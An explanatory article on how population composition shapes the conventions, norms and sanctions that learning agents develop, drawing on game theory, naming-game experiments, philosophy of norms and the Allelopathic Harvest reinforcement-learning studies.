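# How the make-up of a population shapes the conventions, norms and sanctions that learning agents develop

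## What are conventions, norms and sanctions among learning agents?

A convention is a shared way of acting that each member of a population has reason to follow as long as the others do, even though another way would have worked as well. For example, drivers keep right in North America and left in Britain. Neither side is better in itself; a driver only needs to be on the side that other drivers expect. Greetings, word meanings and money work in much the same way. Most of these conventions grew, without being planned, out of many separate encounters in which people tried to fit in with whoever they met.

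In this field, an agent is anything that chooses actions and can change its choices with experience, such as a person in a laboratory experiment, a few lines of code with a memory, a neural network or a chatbot. When many agents meet repeatedly, they often settle on common practices that no programmer wrote in, and they sometimes penalize agents that depart from them. The practices they settle on depend partly on population composition, meaning what the members prefer, which groups and roles they have, how many there are, who meets whom, and who joins or leaves. Philosophers, economists, physicists and computer scientists have worked on the subject, and they sometimes use the same word to mean different things.

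### Driving, and Bach or Stravinsky

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In a simple example, two drivers each choose to drive on the left or the right. *Convention for One* (2026) sets out the standard version, in which each driver gets a payoff of 1 if their choices match and 0 if they do not. Osborne (2004), in *Nash Equilibrium*, defines an equilibrium as a set of actions, one for each player, such that no player can do better by switching while the others stay put. It is an equilibrium for both drivers to choose left or for both to choose right, because a driver who switches alone drops from 1 to 0.

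The two drivers want the same thing, but players' preferences can also partly conflict, as in a game that Osborne calls Bach or Stravinsky (many books call it the battle of the sexes). Two people want to go to a concert together. Player 1 prefers Bach and player 2 prefers Stravinsky, but each would rather hear the other's favorite together than their own favorite alone. In each cell, player 1's payoff comes first.

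| | Player 2 goes to Bach | Player 2 goes to Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 goes to Bach** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 goes to Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

If both players go to Bach, player 1 would fall from 2 to 0 by leaving and player 2 would fall from 1 to 0, so neither moves and the pair is in equilibrium. Both going to Stravinsky is also an equilibrium, with the numbers swapped. In the other two cells, the players are in different halls and get 0 each. Either could gain by joining the other, so neither cell is stable. Player 1 prefers the Bach equilibrium and player 2 prefers the Stravinsky equilibrium, because each gets 2 in the one they prefer and 1 in the other. The payoffs don't determine who should give way.

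In a third equilibrium, each player goes to their favorite concert with probability 2/3 and to the other with probability 1/3. Player 1 then expects 2/3 from either choice (2 × 1/3 from Bach, 1 × 2/3 from Stravinsky) and has no reason to change the odds. The same is true of player 2. They meet four times in nine, and each averages 2/3 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Convention*, 2007). That is less than the 1 that the disappointed player gets under a settled convention, so an agent can have good reason to keep to a convention that favors somebody else.

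Osborne suggests extending a two-player game to a population by imagining a large pool of people for each player's position, with one person drawn at random from each pool every time the game is played. Nobody gets to know a particular opponent, so people learn how a typical opponent behaves. An equilibrium is a steady state of the whole population.

The philosopher David Lewis built the modern account of convention on games like these in the book *Convention* (1969). On Lewis's definition, a regularity in behavior is a convention of a population when five things hold:

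1. Everyone follows it.
2. Everyone expects the others to follow it.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions.
4. Everyone prefers that the last person follow it too, given that all the rest do.
5. Some other, incompatible regularity would have met that same test if people had followed it instead.

All of this must also be common knowledge: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

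Two parts of Lewis's account fit learning agents badly. The first is the third condition, which Bach or Stravinsky violates, though *Convention for One* notes that many later writers in Lewis's tradition study conventions under partial conflict of interest anyway. The second is common knowledge. Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, object that accounts of this kind assume unrealistically rational individuals, and argue that mere habit can support a convention. They borrow David Hume's example of two rowers who find a common stroke by trial and error and need not share a language. The looser definition at the start of this section covers the rowers and keeps the two features that matter most in Lewis's account, that a convention is arbitrary and that it sustains itself.

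### Norms and sanctions

A norm is a pattern of behavior that a group treats as required or forbidden, so departures from it draw sanctions. A sanction is a penalty that one agent imposes on another in response to its behavior. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, count everything from imprisonment to frowns and gossip as sanctions, and also include smiles, since approval influences people too. Simulations usually need cruder sanctions. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) place a newcomer in a simulated community with a hidden rule. When any agent breaks the rule, a red X visible to everyone marks it for one step. A newcomer that breaks the rule also loses a fixed amount of reward. Agents can still make the forbidden move, which distinguishes a norm from a physical constraint.

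Sanctions matter most where following the pattern goes against an agent's own interest. In Osborne's example, two people share a project and each can work hard or goof off. If both work, each gets 2 points; if both goof off, each gets 1; if only one works, the worker gets 0 and the idler 3. Like Bach or Stravinsky, this is a mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Each player gets more by goofing off, whether the other works (3 against 2) or not (1 against 0), so they end up with 1 each when they could have had 2. If a sanction takes 2 points from anyone who goofs off, an idler gets 1 when the other player works and −1 when the other goofs off. Working still gives 2 and 0, so it is now the better choice in both cases. This example leaves out who imposes the sanction and what they lose by doing so.

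Leibo and colleagues accept that sanctioning sustains norms but distrust explanations based on calculating payoffs. They argue that small changes in the payoffs can reverse a result, and that a modeler rarely has good grounds for choosing one set of numbers over another. They think people act by asking, in effect, what someone like them does in a situation like this one. The two sides disagree about what drives individuals, but both can agree that a norm exists where sanctions support a pattern of behavior.

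A convention need not be a norm. Two friends who always meet at the same café have a convention, but neither would punish the other for proposing a different place. Not littering is a norm but not a convention in Lewis's sense. As *A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems* (Mahmoud, Ahmad and colleagues, 2014) explains, carrying trash to a bin is a nuisance for the person who does it but benefits everyone else, so each person is tempted to drop it even when all the others behave. Driving on the right is both a convention and a norm, since a driver on the wrong side risks a collision and a fine.

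Lewis thought that conventions tend to become norms, because a person who breaks one acts against the wishes of everyone concerned, including their own, and so invites reproach. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that this tendency does not make sanctions part of what a convention is, since a population could follow a convention without anyone trying to enforce it. Her point is a good reason to distinguish conventions from norms, though it leaves open how an observer can tell a norm from a mere regularity. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) makes a similar distinction, counting behavior as normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages its opposite.

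### Three kinds of learner

The simplest learners combine a fixed rule with a short memory. Suppose an agent remembers its last five encounters and drives on whichever side of the road most of those partners used. If three drove on the right and two on the left, it drives on the right, but two more encounters with left-hand drivers may make it switch. Learning changes only the contents of the memory. Simulating thousands of these agents takes little computing power, and researchers can often work out mathematically what a population of them will do.

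In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at once, by trial and error, from the rewards their actions bring. Köster and colleagues give each agent its own neural network, which takes in what the agent can see of a small grid world and outputs a probability for each possible move. After each move, the agent may receive a reward, and training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that moves that led to more reward become more likely. Each network trains only on its own agent's experience. The weights change gradually, and when circumstances change, the agent has to return to trial and error.

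The newest kind of learning agent uses a large language model to produce its choices from a text prompt. In most of these experiments, the model's weights stay fixed. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) used four models from 2023 and 2024. The prompt describes a game in which two players each pick a letter from a list, and both gain 100 points if the letters match or lose 50 if they don't. It then lists both choices and the payoff from each of the agent's last five encounters, gives the current score and asks for a letter. It does not mention the wider population. Each new result is added to the record, replacing the oldest once the record is full, so the agent learns through changes to the text in its prompt. Other designs put more into that text. In NormGym, the agent also writes down its current belief about the hidden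 rule, with a level of confidence, and revises it as it goes.

A language-model agent resembles the simple agent with a memory, except that nobody wrote the rule that turns its memory into a choice. The rule comes from the model's training on human text, which also gives the agent tendencies before its first encounter.

### The naming game

Much of the research on conventions uses one game. In the naming game, agents try to agree on a word for an object, and they only ever meet in pairs. Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues, in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, reduced it to a minimal form, which Baronchelli (2017), in *A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game*, restates for newcomers. Each agent has an inventory, a list of words it knows for the object, and every inventory starts out empty. Each round then goes as follows:

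1. Chance picks two agents, one as speaker and one as hearer.
2. The speaker sends a word chosen at random from its inventory. If the inventory is empty, the speaker invents a word.
3. If the hearer does not have the word, the round is a failure, and the hearer adds the word to its inventory.
4. If the hearer already has the word, the round is a success, and both agents delete every other word they hold.

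Here is one possible run with four agents, A to D. The last four columns show the inventories at the end of each round.

| Round | Speaker → hearer | Word sent | Result | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A → B | dax (new) | failure | dax | dax | – | – |
| 2 | C → D | wug (new) | failure | dax | dax | wug | wug |
| 3 | B → C | dax | failure | dax | dax | wug, dax | wug |
| 4 | D → A | wug | failure | dax, wug | dax | wug, dax | wug |
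| 5 | C → A | dax | success | dax | dax | dax | wug |
| 6 | A → D | dax | failure | dax | dax | dax | wug, dax |
| 7 | B → D | dax | success | dax | dax | dax | dax |

After round 4 the two words are tied, with three agents holding each. C, which holds both words, breaks the tie in round 5 when it happens to send "dax". If it had sent "wug", three agents would have held only "wug" and B would have been the only exception. From round 7 on, nothing can change, because every speaker has only one word to send and every hearer already knows it. The agents now have a convention, though none of them ever had information about the whole group.

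Baronchelli and colleagues give a short proof that the game ends in agreement if it goes on long enough. From any state, one agent may by chance be picked to speak twice in a row to each of the others, using the same word every time. A hearer that lacks the word learns it the first time, and the second time both agents drop all their other words. In a population of N agents, only that word remains after 2(N − 1) such rounds, or six rounds for four agents. A run like this has some small probability p, so the chance that it has not occurred in k successive attempts is at most (1 − p)^k, which shrinks toward zero as k grows. The proof does not show how long agreement takes.

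Experiments tend to use a variant with no speaker or hearer, in which both players choose at the same moment and earn a reward if their words match. In *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, Centola and Baronchelli (2015) had people name a picture of a face, paid them $0.50 for a match and deducted $0.25 for a mismatch. After each round, the players saw only their own choice and their partner's. Ashery and colleagues gave their language models the same kind of task, with points instead of money.

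### The parts of population composition

Whether agents have anything to disagree about depends on their preferences. In the grid world of Köster and colleagues, agents eat berries of several colors. An agent gets a reward of 2 for a berry of its favorite color and 1 for any other, and different agents have different favorites.

A group label is a mark that other agents can see, whether or not it reflects a difference in preference. Every agent in NormGym wears a shirt in one of three colors, and some of the hidden rules about using a door or a seat depend on that color. A role is the part an agent takes in a particular encounter. When two people dance, one steps forward as the other steps back, and *Convention for One* models this as a game in which players score 1 for different actions and 0 for matching ones. An agent's role can change between encounters while its label stays the same.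 B, for example, went from hearer in round 1 to speaker in round 3.

Centola and Baronchelli varied the size of the population, running their game with groups of 24, 48 and 96 people. They also varied the contact pattern, which is the set of pairs that can meet. In one version, players could meet only the four people nearest to them in a row. In another, each player had four partners scattered at random through the group. In the third, anyone could meet anyone.

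Turnover is the replacement of a population's members by newcomers. A care home that replaces two of its ten carers every year has turnover. Li and colleagues describe a new care home employee who has to find out, mostly by watching, where to walk and when it is all right to change the television channel.

Committed agents always follow the same convention. Suppose D in the run above sends "wug" whenever it speaks and ignores what it hears. Rounds 6 and 7 then don't change D's word, so "dax" can never become the word all four agents use.

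## How can a norm be told apart from a mere regularity in behavior?

Suppose that in two populations, agents who meet on a path always step to their left. In one, a wall blocks the space to each agent's right, so left is the only way to go. In the other, there is no wall, and each agent steps left because the others do. Only the second population has a convention, but an observer who records only where agents step would get the same data from both.

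The policed population also has no wall, but its agents penalize anyone who steps right, so it has a norm as well as a convention. To tell the three populations apart, a researcher has to intervene in them, which is easy in a simulation.

| What the researcher does | Walled population | Open population | Policed population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarts the simulation many times | Left every time | Left in some runs, right in others | Left in some runs, right in others |
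| Makes everyone but one agent step right | That agent still steps left | It switches to the right | It switches to the right |
| Makes one agent step right | It hits the wall | It bumps into its partner | It bumps into its partner and gets a penalty |
| Makes many agents step right for a while, then stops | All go back to the left | They go back after a small disturbance, but may stay on the right after a large one | They go back after a small disturbance, but may stay on the right after a large one |
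| Adds a newcomer used to stepping right | It learns from hitting the wall | It learns from collisions | It learns from collisions and penalties |

### What each test can show

Running the simulation repeatedly tests whether the pattern is arbitrary. If independent runs settle on different options, nothing in the environment forced the choice. But language-model agents that pick the same option in nearly every run may still be following a convention, because their training may have biased them toward that option or included descriptions of the experiment. The test also can't identify norms that aren't arbitrary, such as the norm against littering, which could arise in every run.

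The second test, changing what the others do, matters most to the philosopher Bicchieri, whose *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (2014) argues that people follow conventions and social norms conditionally, because of what they expect from others. A very religious man who wears a skullcap as part of a compact with God would wear it whatever his neighbors did, so he isn't following a convention even if all of them wear one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives a similar example: nearly everyone brushes their teeth in the morning, without caring whether others do.

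Agents that learn by habit can fail this test if the researcher doesn't wait long enough. In one experiment, Köster and colleagues trained 12 neural networks and drew 24 players from them at random for each episode, so the majority's favorite berry color varied from one episode to the next. The agents could have earned more by noticing who was present and switching to the color that suited most of them, but they adjusted to one another only gradually, over many episodes of training. A researcher who tested them within a single episode would wrongly conclude that they did not respond to one another.

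An agent may switch to a new group's behavior for several reasons. *Human and nonhuman norms* (Andrews, Fitzpatrick and Westra, 2024) describes a study of vervet monkeys in which some groups preferred blue corn and others pink. Young monkeys picked up their own group's preference, then switched when they moved to a group with the opposite one, even though both colors were available. They may have wanted to fit in, or they may have taken the locals' choice as a sign of which corn was good to eat. *Apes have culture but may not know that they do* describes how to separate these motives in people by comparing their choices in public and in private. Someone who conforms for social reasons will choose the majority's option less often in private.

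Another reason the vervet evidence doesn't establish a norm, according to Andrews and colleagues, is that nobody knows what happens to a monkey that sticks with its old preference. They define a normative regularity as a pattern of conformity that a community maintains by social means, including punishment and rewards such as acceptance and status. Drinking a lot of water on a hot day doesn't qualify, because heat and thirst are enough to explain it.

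That makes sanctions the main evidence for a norm, but they are easy to misread. If all agents comply, there is nothing to punish, so a researcher may have to stage a violation. Also, an act that hurts another agent isn't always a response to what that agent did. In Köster and colleagues' experiments, agents can fire a beam that removes another player for 200 steps. When the researchers added walls that divided the map into four quarters, the agents fired more often. The walls made it harder to escape and forced the agents to compete for nearby berries, so the extra firing doesn't indicate a stricter norm. Evidence of a norm would be a difference in how often agents fire at those who follow the pattern and those who depart from it.

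The last two tests are weak by themselves, because all three populations recover from a small disturbance and in all three a newcomer ends up stepping left. A large disturbance is more informative, because only the walled population is sure to recover from it. The researcher also needs to find out what newcomers learned from. Heyes (2023) argues in *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company* that the vervet newcomers' food choices would be evidence of normative behavior if they changed *because* group members rewarded the local choice or punished the alternative.

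### Expectations about what others do and what they think one should do

Bicchieri explains the difference between a convention and a norm by what people expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the two kinds of expectation involved:

- An empirical expectation is a belief that enough of the relevant group follows the pattern in situations of this kind.
- A normative expectation is a belief that enough of the group expects one to follow it, and perhaps will punish those who don't.

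Empirical expectations are enough to support a convention, because someone who is alone in breaking it mainly hurts themselves. In Bicchieri's example, a population greets strangers by bowing, shaking hands or pressing the palms together. Someone who uses the wrong greeting looks uncouth, but the others lose almost nothing and have no reason to punish them. If many people used the wrong greeting, the loss would become noticeable.

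Norms of cooperation need both kinds. In Osborne's shared project, goofing off pays better whatever the other person does, so expecting others to work doesn't give anybody a reason to work. Bicchieri argues that a norm changes the game by changing what people prefer. If 3 stands for a player's best outcome and 0 for the worst, the new game looks like this, with player 1's ranking first:

| | Player 2 works | Player 2 goofs off |
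|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 works** | 3, 3 | 0, 1 |
| **Player 1 goofs off** | 1, 0 | 2, 2 |

A player now prefers to work if the other works (3 against 1), but still prefers to goof off if the other goofs off (2 against 0). The game therefore has two equilibria, one where everyone follows the norm and one where no one does. Under the 2-point sanction described earlier, by contrast, a player's best choice doesn't depend on what the other does. A norm that depends on others following it can collapse. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a large group of thieves moves into an honest community, and people stop expecting honesty from one another and lose their reason to be honest.

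Some evidence suggests that the two expectations have separate effects on people. *Perceived legitimacy of normative expectations motivates compliance with social norms* reports an experiment in which some participants could break a norm undetected. Their compliance depended on whether they saw others' normative expectations as legitimate.

Bicchieri's conditions are hard to meet for an agent with no concept of a rule. Such an agent could perhaps have an empirical expectation, since a network's estimate of its future reward already reflects what other agents usually do. A normative expectation is harder to find, because it is a belief about what other agents believe one should do. The agents in the berry world show no sign of having beliefs about each other's beliefs, and it is doubtful that they have any opinions about what others should do in the first place. On a strict reading, they can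 have conventions but not social norms. Andrews and colleagues think that this standard is too strict. In their view, beliefs about beliefs are useful for predicting and interpreting behavior, and simpler kinds of learning can often do the same.

To test whether expectations affect a language-model agent's choices, an experimenter could change what the agent has seen of others' approval, keep what it has seen of their behavior fixed, and check whether its choices change. This is a better test than asking the agent what it thinks others expect, because it will readily answer, and the answer doesn't prove that the expectation affects its choices.

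### A shared classification plus enforcement

Another approach starts with how agents classify acts. In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast model a legal order without police or any other central enforcer, in which ordinary people punish wrongful acts collectively. An institution supplies what Hadfield and Weingast call a common logic for classifying behavior as wrongful or not.

The classification matters because punishment often works only when several people join in. Suppose a merchant cheats a customer. If only that customer stops coming back, he loses a convenient shop and barely hurts the merchant, but a boycott by most customers would make cheating unprofitable. Each customer therefore has to judge whether the others will see the same act as cheating. If some consider a late delivery wrong and others don't, a boycott over late deliveries will probably fail. Hadfield and Weingast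 argue that this need to coordinate can explain features of law such as its generality and stability.

Their subject is law, and most norms have no institution behind them. But if agents can arrive at a common classification without an institution, the same two parts give a workable account of a norm: members of a group classify the same acts as wrongful, and they act against those acts. A researcher can check for both, without asking whether agents have beliefs about beliefs, by showing each agent the same set of acts and recording which ones it punishes. If the lists match, the agents share a classification, at least in their behavior. An agent can do this without a concept of a rule, as long as it consistently responds differently to the two kinds of act.

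### Measuring how far a group departs from its members' tastes

Köster and colleagues take a more statistical approach. They measure how much a group's joint behavior differs from what its members would do if each followed only its own taste. Their measure has three parts.

The first is a signature, a set of numbers that summarizes what the group has done. In the berry world, where agents can replant unripe berries in any color, the signature is the share of berries in each color. A valid signature must depend on the agents' actions. It must not change if someone adds an agent that eats berries but never plants any. Each group's ideal outcome must also give a different extreme value, such as all red or all blue.

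The second part is a baseline, which is the signature we would expect if every agent worked only for its own favorite color. Köster and colleagues assume that all agents are equally able to get their way, so each color's share of the baseline equals the share of agents who prefer it. The third part is the distance between the actual signature and the baseline, for which they allow any standard measure of distance between distributions.

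One population in the study had 24 agents, split by preferred berry color into groups of 11, 5, 4 and 4. There were five colors. The largest group preferred red, and no group preferred the fifth color. Dividing each group's size by 24 gives the baseline. The outcome below is invented to show the arithmetic.

| Color preferred by | Baseline | Invented outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 agents (red) | 0.46 | 0.70 | +0.24 |
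| 5 agents | 0.21 | 0.10 | −0.11 |
| 4 agents | 0.17 | 0.10 | −0.07 |
| 4 other agents | 0.17 | 0.10 | −0.07 |
| No agents | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A simple choice of distance is half the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs:

distance = ½ × Σ |outcome − baseline|

Before rounding, this comes to 0.24, which means that 24% of the berries, or about 166 of the 685 plants, would have to change color to match the baseline. Some agents must have planted red even though they preferred another color, or at least stopped planting their own favorites.

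The distance shows that the outcome doesn't match the members' tastes, but not that the members agreed on anything. At the start of every episode, each color has a share of 0.20, and this even mix is 0.27 from the baseline, farther than the invented outcome is. A population that never planted anything would therefore look more conventional than one that had turned 70% of the field red. It makes sense to read the distance together with a measure of how concentrated the colors are, such as the entropy that Köster and colleagues report, which is highest when all colors are equally common.

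Even with that addition, the measure detects only coordination, not how agents treat those who plant other colors. When Köster and colleagues switched off the beam, so that agents could no longer remove one another, the population settled on one color more thoroughly. A population can therefore score high even if no agent uses the beam to penalize another.

### Fixed thresholds

Many older simulations used a simpler standard, under which a norm had emerged once a fixed share of agents, such as 90%, chose the same action. This fits a tradition, which Mahmoud and colleagues trace to game theory and decision theory, of counting a behavior as successful once the majority has adopted it. A threshold is useful for comparing how quickly different populations reach agreement, but as a test for a norm it can both count mere regularities as norms and miss actual norms.

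The walled population passes the 90% threshold with a score of 100%. The berry-planting agents would fail it if it were applied to berry colors, even when they have clearly coordinated. In the experiments of Köster and colleagues, the leading color tended to level off at about 58% of the berries, because beyond that point agents gained more by eating than by planting. The researchers still count this as a convention.

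Thresholds also miss patterns that depend on who the agent is. If agents in red shirts must use one door and everyone else must use another, compliance can be perfect even though neither door gets 90% of the traffic. The same problem arises when two neighborhoods have opposite conventions, since the overall split may be nearly even.

People can also recognize a norm while avoiding the behavior it calls for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1972 study of the Ik, who were starving at the time. They hunted alone so they wouldn't have to share their catch, and they avoided accepting gifts. An observer would have counted few acts of sharing, but people would have had no reason to evade the norm of sharing unless it still existed. Groups also tend to tolerate more deviance when a norm is new or unimportant, and individuals differ in how many others they need to see following a norm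 before they comply, so no single percentage of compliance can suit all of these cases.

### Is enforcement enough?

Heyes (2023) argues in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* that researchers should stop identifying norms with rules in people's heads, because it isn't clear what such a rule would be if it isn't a sentence. Heyes instead describes three kinds of behavior. Compliance is doing what the group approves of and avoiding what it forbids. Enforcement is reacting well to approved behavior and badly to forbidden behavior. Commentary is talk about what people ought to do. An agent complies, rather than merely conforming, to the extent that its behavior matches what its group enforces or says people ought to do.

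On this account, enforcement can come from a simple dislike of the unfamiliar. People and other animals tend to like what is familiar and to find surprises unpleasant, so an agent that sees an unfamiliar act feels bad and is more likely to be unfriendly to whoever did it. This unfriendliness works as a punishment, though the agent need not classify the act as wrong or intend to change anyone's behavior. Heyes supports this with evidence that people conflate what is common with what is right. In one study, children aged 4 to 13 learned that a group usually listened to a certain kind of music. They disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and explained this with phrases like "that's not allowed."

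Monsó and Moore (2023) reply in *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* that the test may now be too weak. If compliance and enforcement are enough, many animals with quite simple minds have norms, which Monsó and Moore find improbable. If commentary is also necessary, Heyes has ruled out animal norms by definition. They ask whether even fruit flies would count, since female flies copy one another's choice of mates and so create local traditions. They also point to chimpanzees that looked longer at videos of infanticide than at videos of aggression between adults, although only one showed any sign of being upset.

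In response, Heyes accepts that animals could have norms. What Heyes calls implicit normativity requires only compliance and enforcement, while explicit normativity also requires commentary, and therefore language. By this standard, the flies' copying isn't a norm because it isn't enforced, but this leaves open how simple enforcement can be. Birch (2023), in *Affect Is at the Heart of Norm Psychology*, also finds Heyes's account of implicit normativity too minimal. Andrews and colleagues use an even broader category, and they deliberately include the behavior of Mormon crickets, which march in swarms and eat any cricket that drops out. They count this as a normative regularity to avoid excluding possible mechanisms before anyone has studied them.

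Monsó and Moore have a point, at least if the aim is to find populations that treat some acts as forbidden. A cricket that eats a straggler gets a meal, and it would be odd to say that it objects to straggling. But a test for norms need not require language. A researcher can stage two acts in front of a trained network, a rare, harmless one that is permitted and a common, harmful one that is forbidden. A network that merely dislikes novelty will punish only the rare act, while one that has learned to classify acts as permitted or forbidden will punish only the common one.

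## Which convention wins when agents prefer different ones?

In Bach or Stravinsky, either concert can become the convention, and the payoffs don't determine which. In a larger population, one side may outnumber the other, care more about the result, or keep to its choice more firmly. Köster and colleagues tested several such influences in 2020 with their berry-growing agents, in a game called Allelopathic Harvest.

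### The rules of Allelopathic Harvest

The game puts 24 agents on a grid with 685 berry plants, 137 in each of five colors. All the plants start unripe, and an episode lasts 8,000 steps. Each agent sees only the 11-by-11 window of squares around it. It eats a ripe berry by walking over it, which gives a reward of 2 or 1 depending on the agent's taste, and the plant becomes unripe again. Replanting an unripe berry brings no immediate reward, but the agent takes on the color it planted, so others can see what it last planted. The beam that removes a rival takes 200 steps to recharge.

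In the standard version, four groups of six agents each prefer a different color, and nobody prefers the fifth.

On every step, each unripe berry has a small chance of ripening. The chance depends on how many plants on the whole map share its color, and it rises more and more steeply as the color spreads, so berries ripen faster in a field of one color than in an evenly mixed one. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) uses a simpler version with 16 agents, three colors and 348 plants, in which the chance per step is five in a million times the number of plants of the berry's color. An unripe berry takes about 1,700 steps to ripen on average when there are 116 plants of each color, and about 575 when all 348 plants have the same color. The advantage of a single color is even larger in the 2020 version.

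All the agents would therefore gain from agreeing on a color, but each group would prefer that it be the group's own color. Planting also takes time that each agent could otherwise spend eating.

### Why a disliked color can last

A field of one color is an equilibrium even for agents who dislike that color. Suppose the field is entirely red and one agent prefers blue. If it replants a few berries in blue, those berries ripen very slowly because there are so few of them, and the remaining red ones ripen a little more slowly than before. Köster and colleagues prove that an agent can't gain by doing this alone as long as

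t < (F(1) − F(1 − d)) / F(d)

Here t is the agent's reward for a favorite berry divided by its reward for a red one, and d is the largest share of the field that one agent can replant. F(x) is the rate at which a color produces ripe berries when it fills a share x of the field. The top of the fraction is the loss of red berries, and the bottom is the gain in blue ones.

Suppose, for example, that F(x) = x³ and d is 1/24, an equal share of the field for each agent, or about 29 plants. The red harvest falls from 1 to (23/24)³, or 0.880, a loss of 0.120. The blue harvest is (1/24)³, or 0.00007. Before rounding, the loss is 1,657 times the blue harvest, so the agent would have to like blue berries more than that many times as much as red ones for replanting to be worthwhile. In most of the experiments, t is 2.

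This argument depends on ripening speeding up as a color spreads. If F(x) were simply x, the loss and the gain would be equal, the limit would be 1, and any agent with a favorite color could gain by planting it. The condition covers only agents that act alone. If a group could replant half the field in blue, the limit under the cubic curve would be 7. If t were 2, the group would have to convert about 79% of the field for its members to be better off.

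The trained agents behaved as the proof suggests. When the field started all yellow, four equal groups with different favorites learned to leave it yellow, and they ate as much as a population in which every agent preferred yellow. Köster and colleagues also report, without plotting the result, that a yellow field did not turn red even when all 24 agents preferred red. Every agent would have gained from a red field, but the first to plant red would have lost by doing so.

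### The start-up and free-rider problems

When the field starts with a mix of colors, the agents face two obstacles. The first is the start-up problem. While few agents are planting any one color, an agent that plants is likely to waste its time, because the others may plant a different color or none. The free-rider problem comes later, when one color has spread and each agent would rather eat while others finish the planting. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021), which uses an adapted version of the game, attributes the start-up problem to fear and the free-rider problem to greed.

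Köster and colleagues separated the two by changing the starting field and the agents' tastes.

| Field at the start | Agents' favorite colors | Harvest | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| All yellow | Yellow for everyone | Highest | None |
| All yellow | Four equal groups | Highest | None, but the yellow group earns more |
| Five colors equally | The same for everyone | Lower | Free riding |
| Five colors equally | Four equal groups | Lowest | Start-up and free riding |

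In the third setting, the agents agree on the color, yet planting stalls at about 58% of the field. On the cubic curve used above, a color with 58% of the field ripens at only about a fifth of its maximum rate. In the fourth setting, the groups also work against one another, and agents remove each other more often.

A large group makes the start-up problem easier, because an agent that shares its favorite color with many others is less likely to plant in vain. To test this, Köster and colleagues varied the size of the yellow group and divided the other agents equally among red, green and blue. In each run, either one color spread and the harvest was large, or no color got far ahead and the harvest stayed small. Yellow had spread widely in all seven runs with large harvests. A large group seemed necessary for success but didn't guarantee it, and seven successes are too few to determine how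 large the group has to be.

### Numbers and strength of taste

The largest group's preferred convention can win even if that group isn't a majority. In a longer training run with the groups of 11, 5, 4 and 4, each group at first planted its own color. Then the blue group began to plant red, the favorite of the 11, and later the yellow group did too, until red was the most common color. The agents also planted less and less, which suggests that they were undoing one another's work less often. The blue and yellow groups still got twice as much reward from a berry of their own color as from a red one, but red berries had become much easier to find. Runs from other random starting points gave similar results.

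A smaller group can win if its reward for its preferred convention is high enough. Köster and colleagues set 16 agents, with the usual rewards of 2 and 1, against 8 agents whose reward for their own favorite color varied from run to run. When that reward was very high, the eight could shift the field toward their color. This is reasonable evidence that the strength of a preference matters, but it doesn't establish how strong the preference must be to make up for being outnumbered two to one.

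Köster and colleagues also expected a group to benefit from having a few very keen members, who might start planting before the rest. In six runs, they compared two groups of eight agents that each got 3 for their favorite berry with a third group of eight whose rewards ranged from 2 to 5 and averaged 3. The uniform groups generally did better. They suggest that a group has to act together to reach critical mass. Perhaps the members with a reward of 2 gave up early and the keen ones couldn't make up for them, though six runs provide little evidence.

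Economic theory also treats group size and strength of preference differently. *Competing conventions* (Neary, 2012) analyzes a game in which two groups prefer different conventions and everyone interacts with everyone else. Being relatively larger or adapting faster never hurts a group's chances of having its convention win. But if the smaller group's preferences are strong enough, there is an equilibrium in which each group keeps to its own favorite and members of different groups fail to coordinate.

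Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, had 240 students play this game in populations of 20 for 200 rounds. In one version, 11 players belonged to group A and 9 to group B. Payoffs for matching on each option were as follows:

| | Both choose option a | Both choose option b |
|---|---|---|
| Group A player gets | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Group B player gets | 0.33 | 0.67 |

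Each player's score was the average over all 19 others. A group A player does better with option a once more than 43% of the others choose it. A group B player has a stronger preference, so the share must exceed 67%. Between those two levels, each player does best by choosing their own group's favorite, and the population splits. Group A players then get 0.30 and group B players 0.28, which is less than they would get if their whole group adopted the other group's favorite (0.43 and 0.33).

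The students didn't settle permanently on any outcome. More than 92% of their choices were the best reply to the previous round, but each population still moved between the split and the two shared conventions 5 to 27 times. Most departures from the best reply favored the player's own group. In the version above, when a was the better choice, group B players still chose b about 21% of the time, while group A players did so about 2% of the time. In exit surveys, some students said they had deviated to signal that they were unhappy with the current state. The students could see only how many players had chosen each option, so they couldn't treat the two groups differently. Visible group labels would have allowed other conventions, such as giving one group the larger share of a resource.

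Strong preferences had a clearer advantage in *Behavioral experiments on biased voting in networks* (Kearns, Judd and colleagues, 2009). In each game, 36 students had one minute to agree unanimously on red or blue, seeing only the choices of their neighbors in a network. If they failed, nobody was paid. In 27 of the games, one side could earn $1.50 for agreement on its favorite color and $0.50 for the other color, while the opposing side could earn $1.25 and $0.75. The students agreed in 22 of these games, and the side with the stronger preference got its color in 18. When both sides had strong preferences, only 14 of 27 games ended in agreement.

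A group's position in the network could matter more than its size. In another set of 27 games, Kearns and colleagues gave one preference to the 6, 9 or 14 students with the most neighbors and the opposite preference to everyone else. The students agreed in 24 of these games, always on the minority's color.

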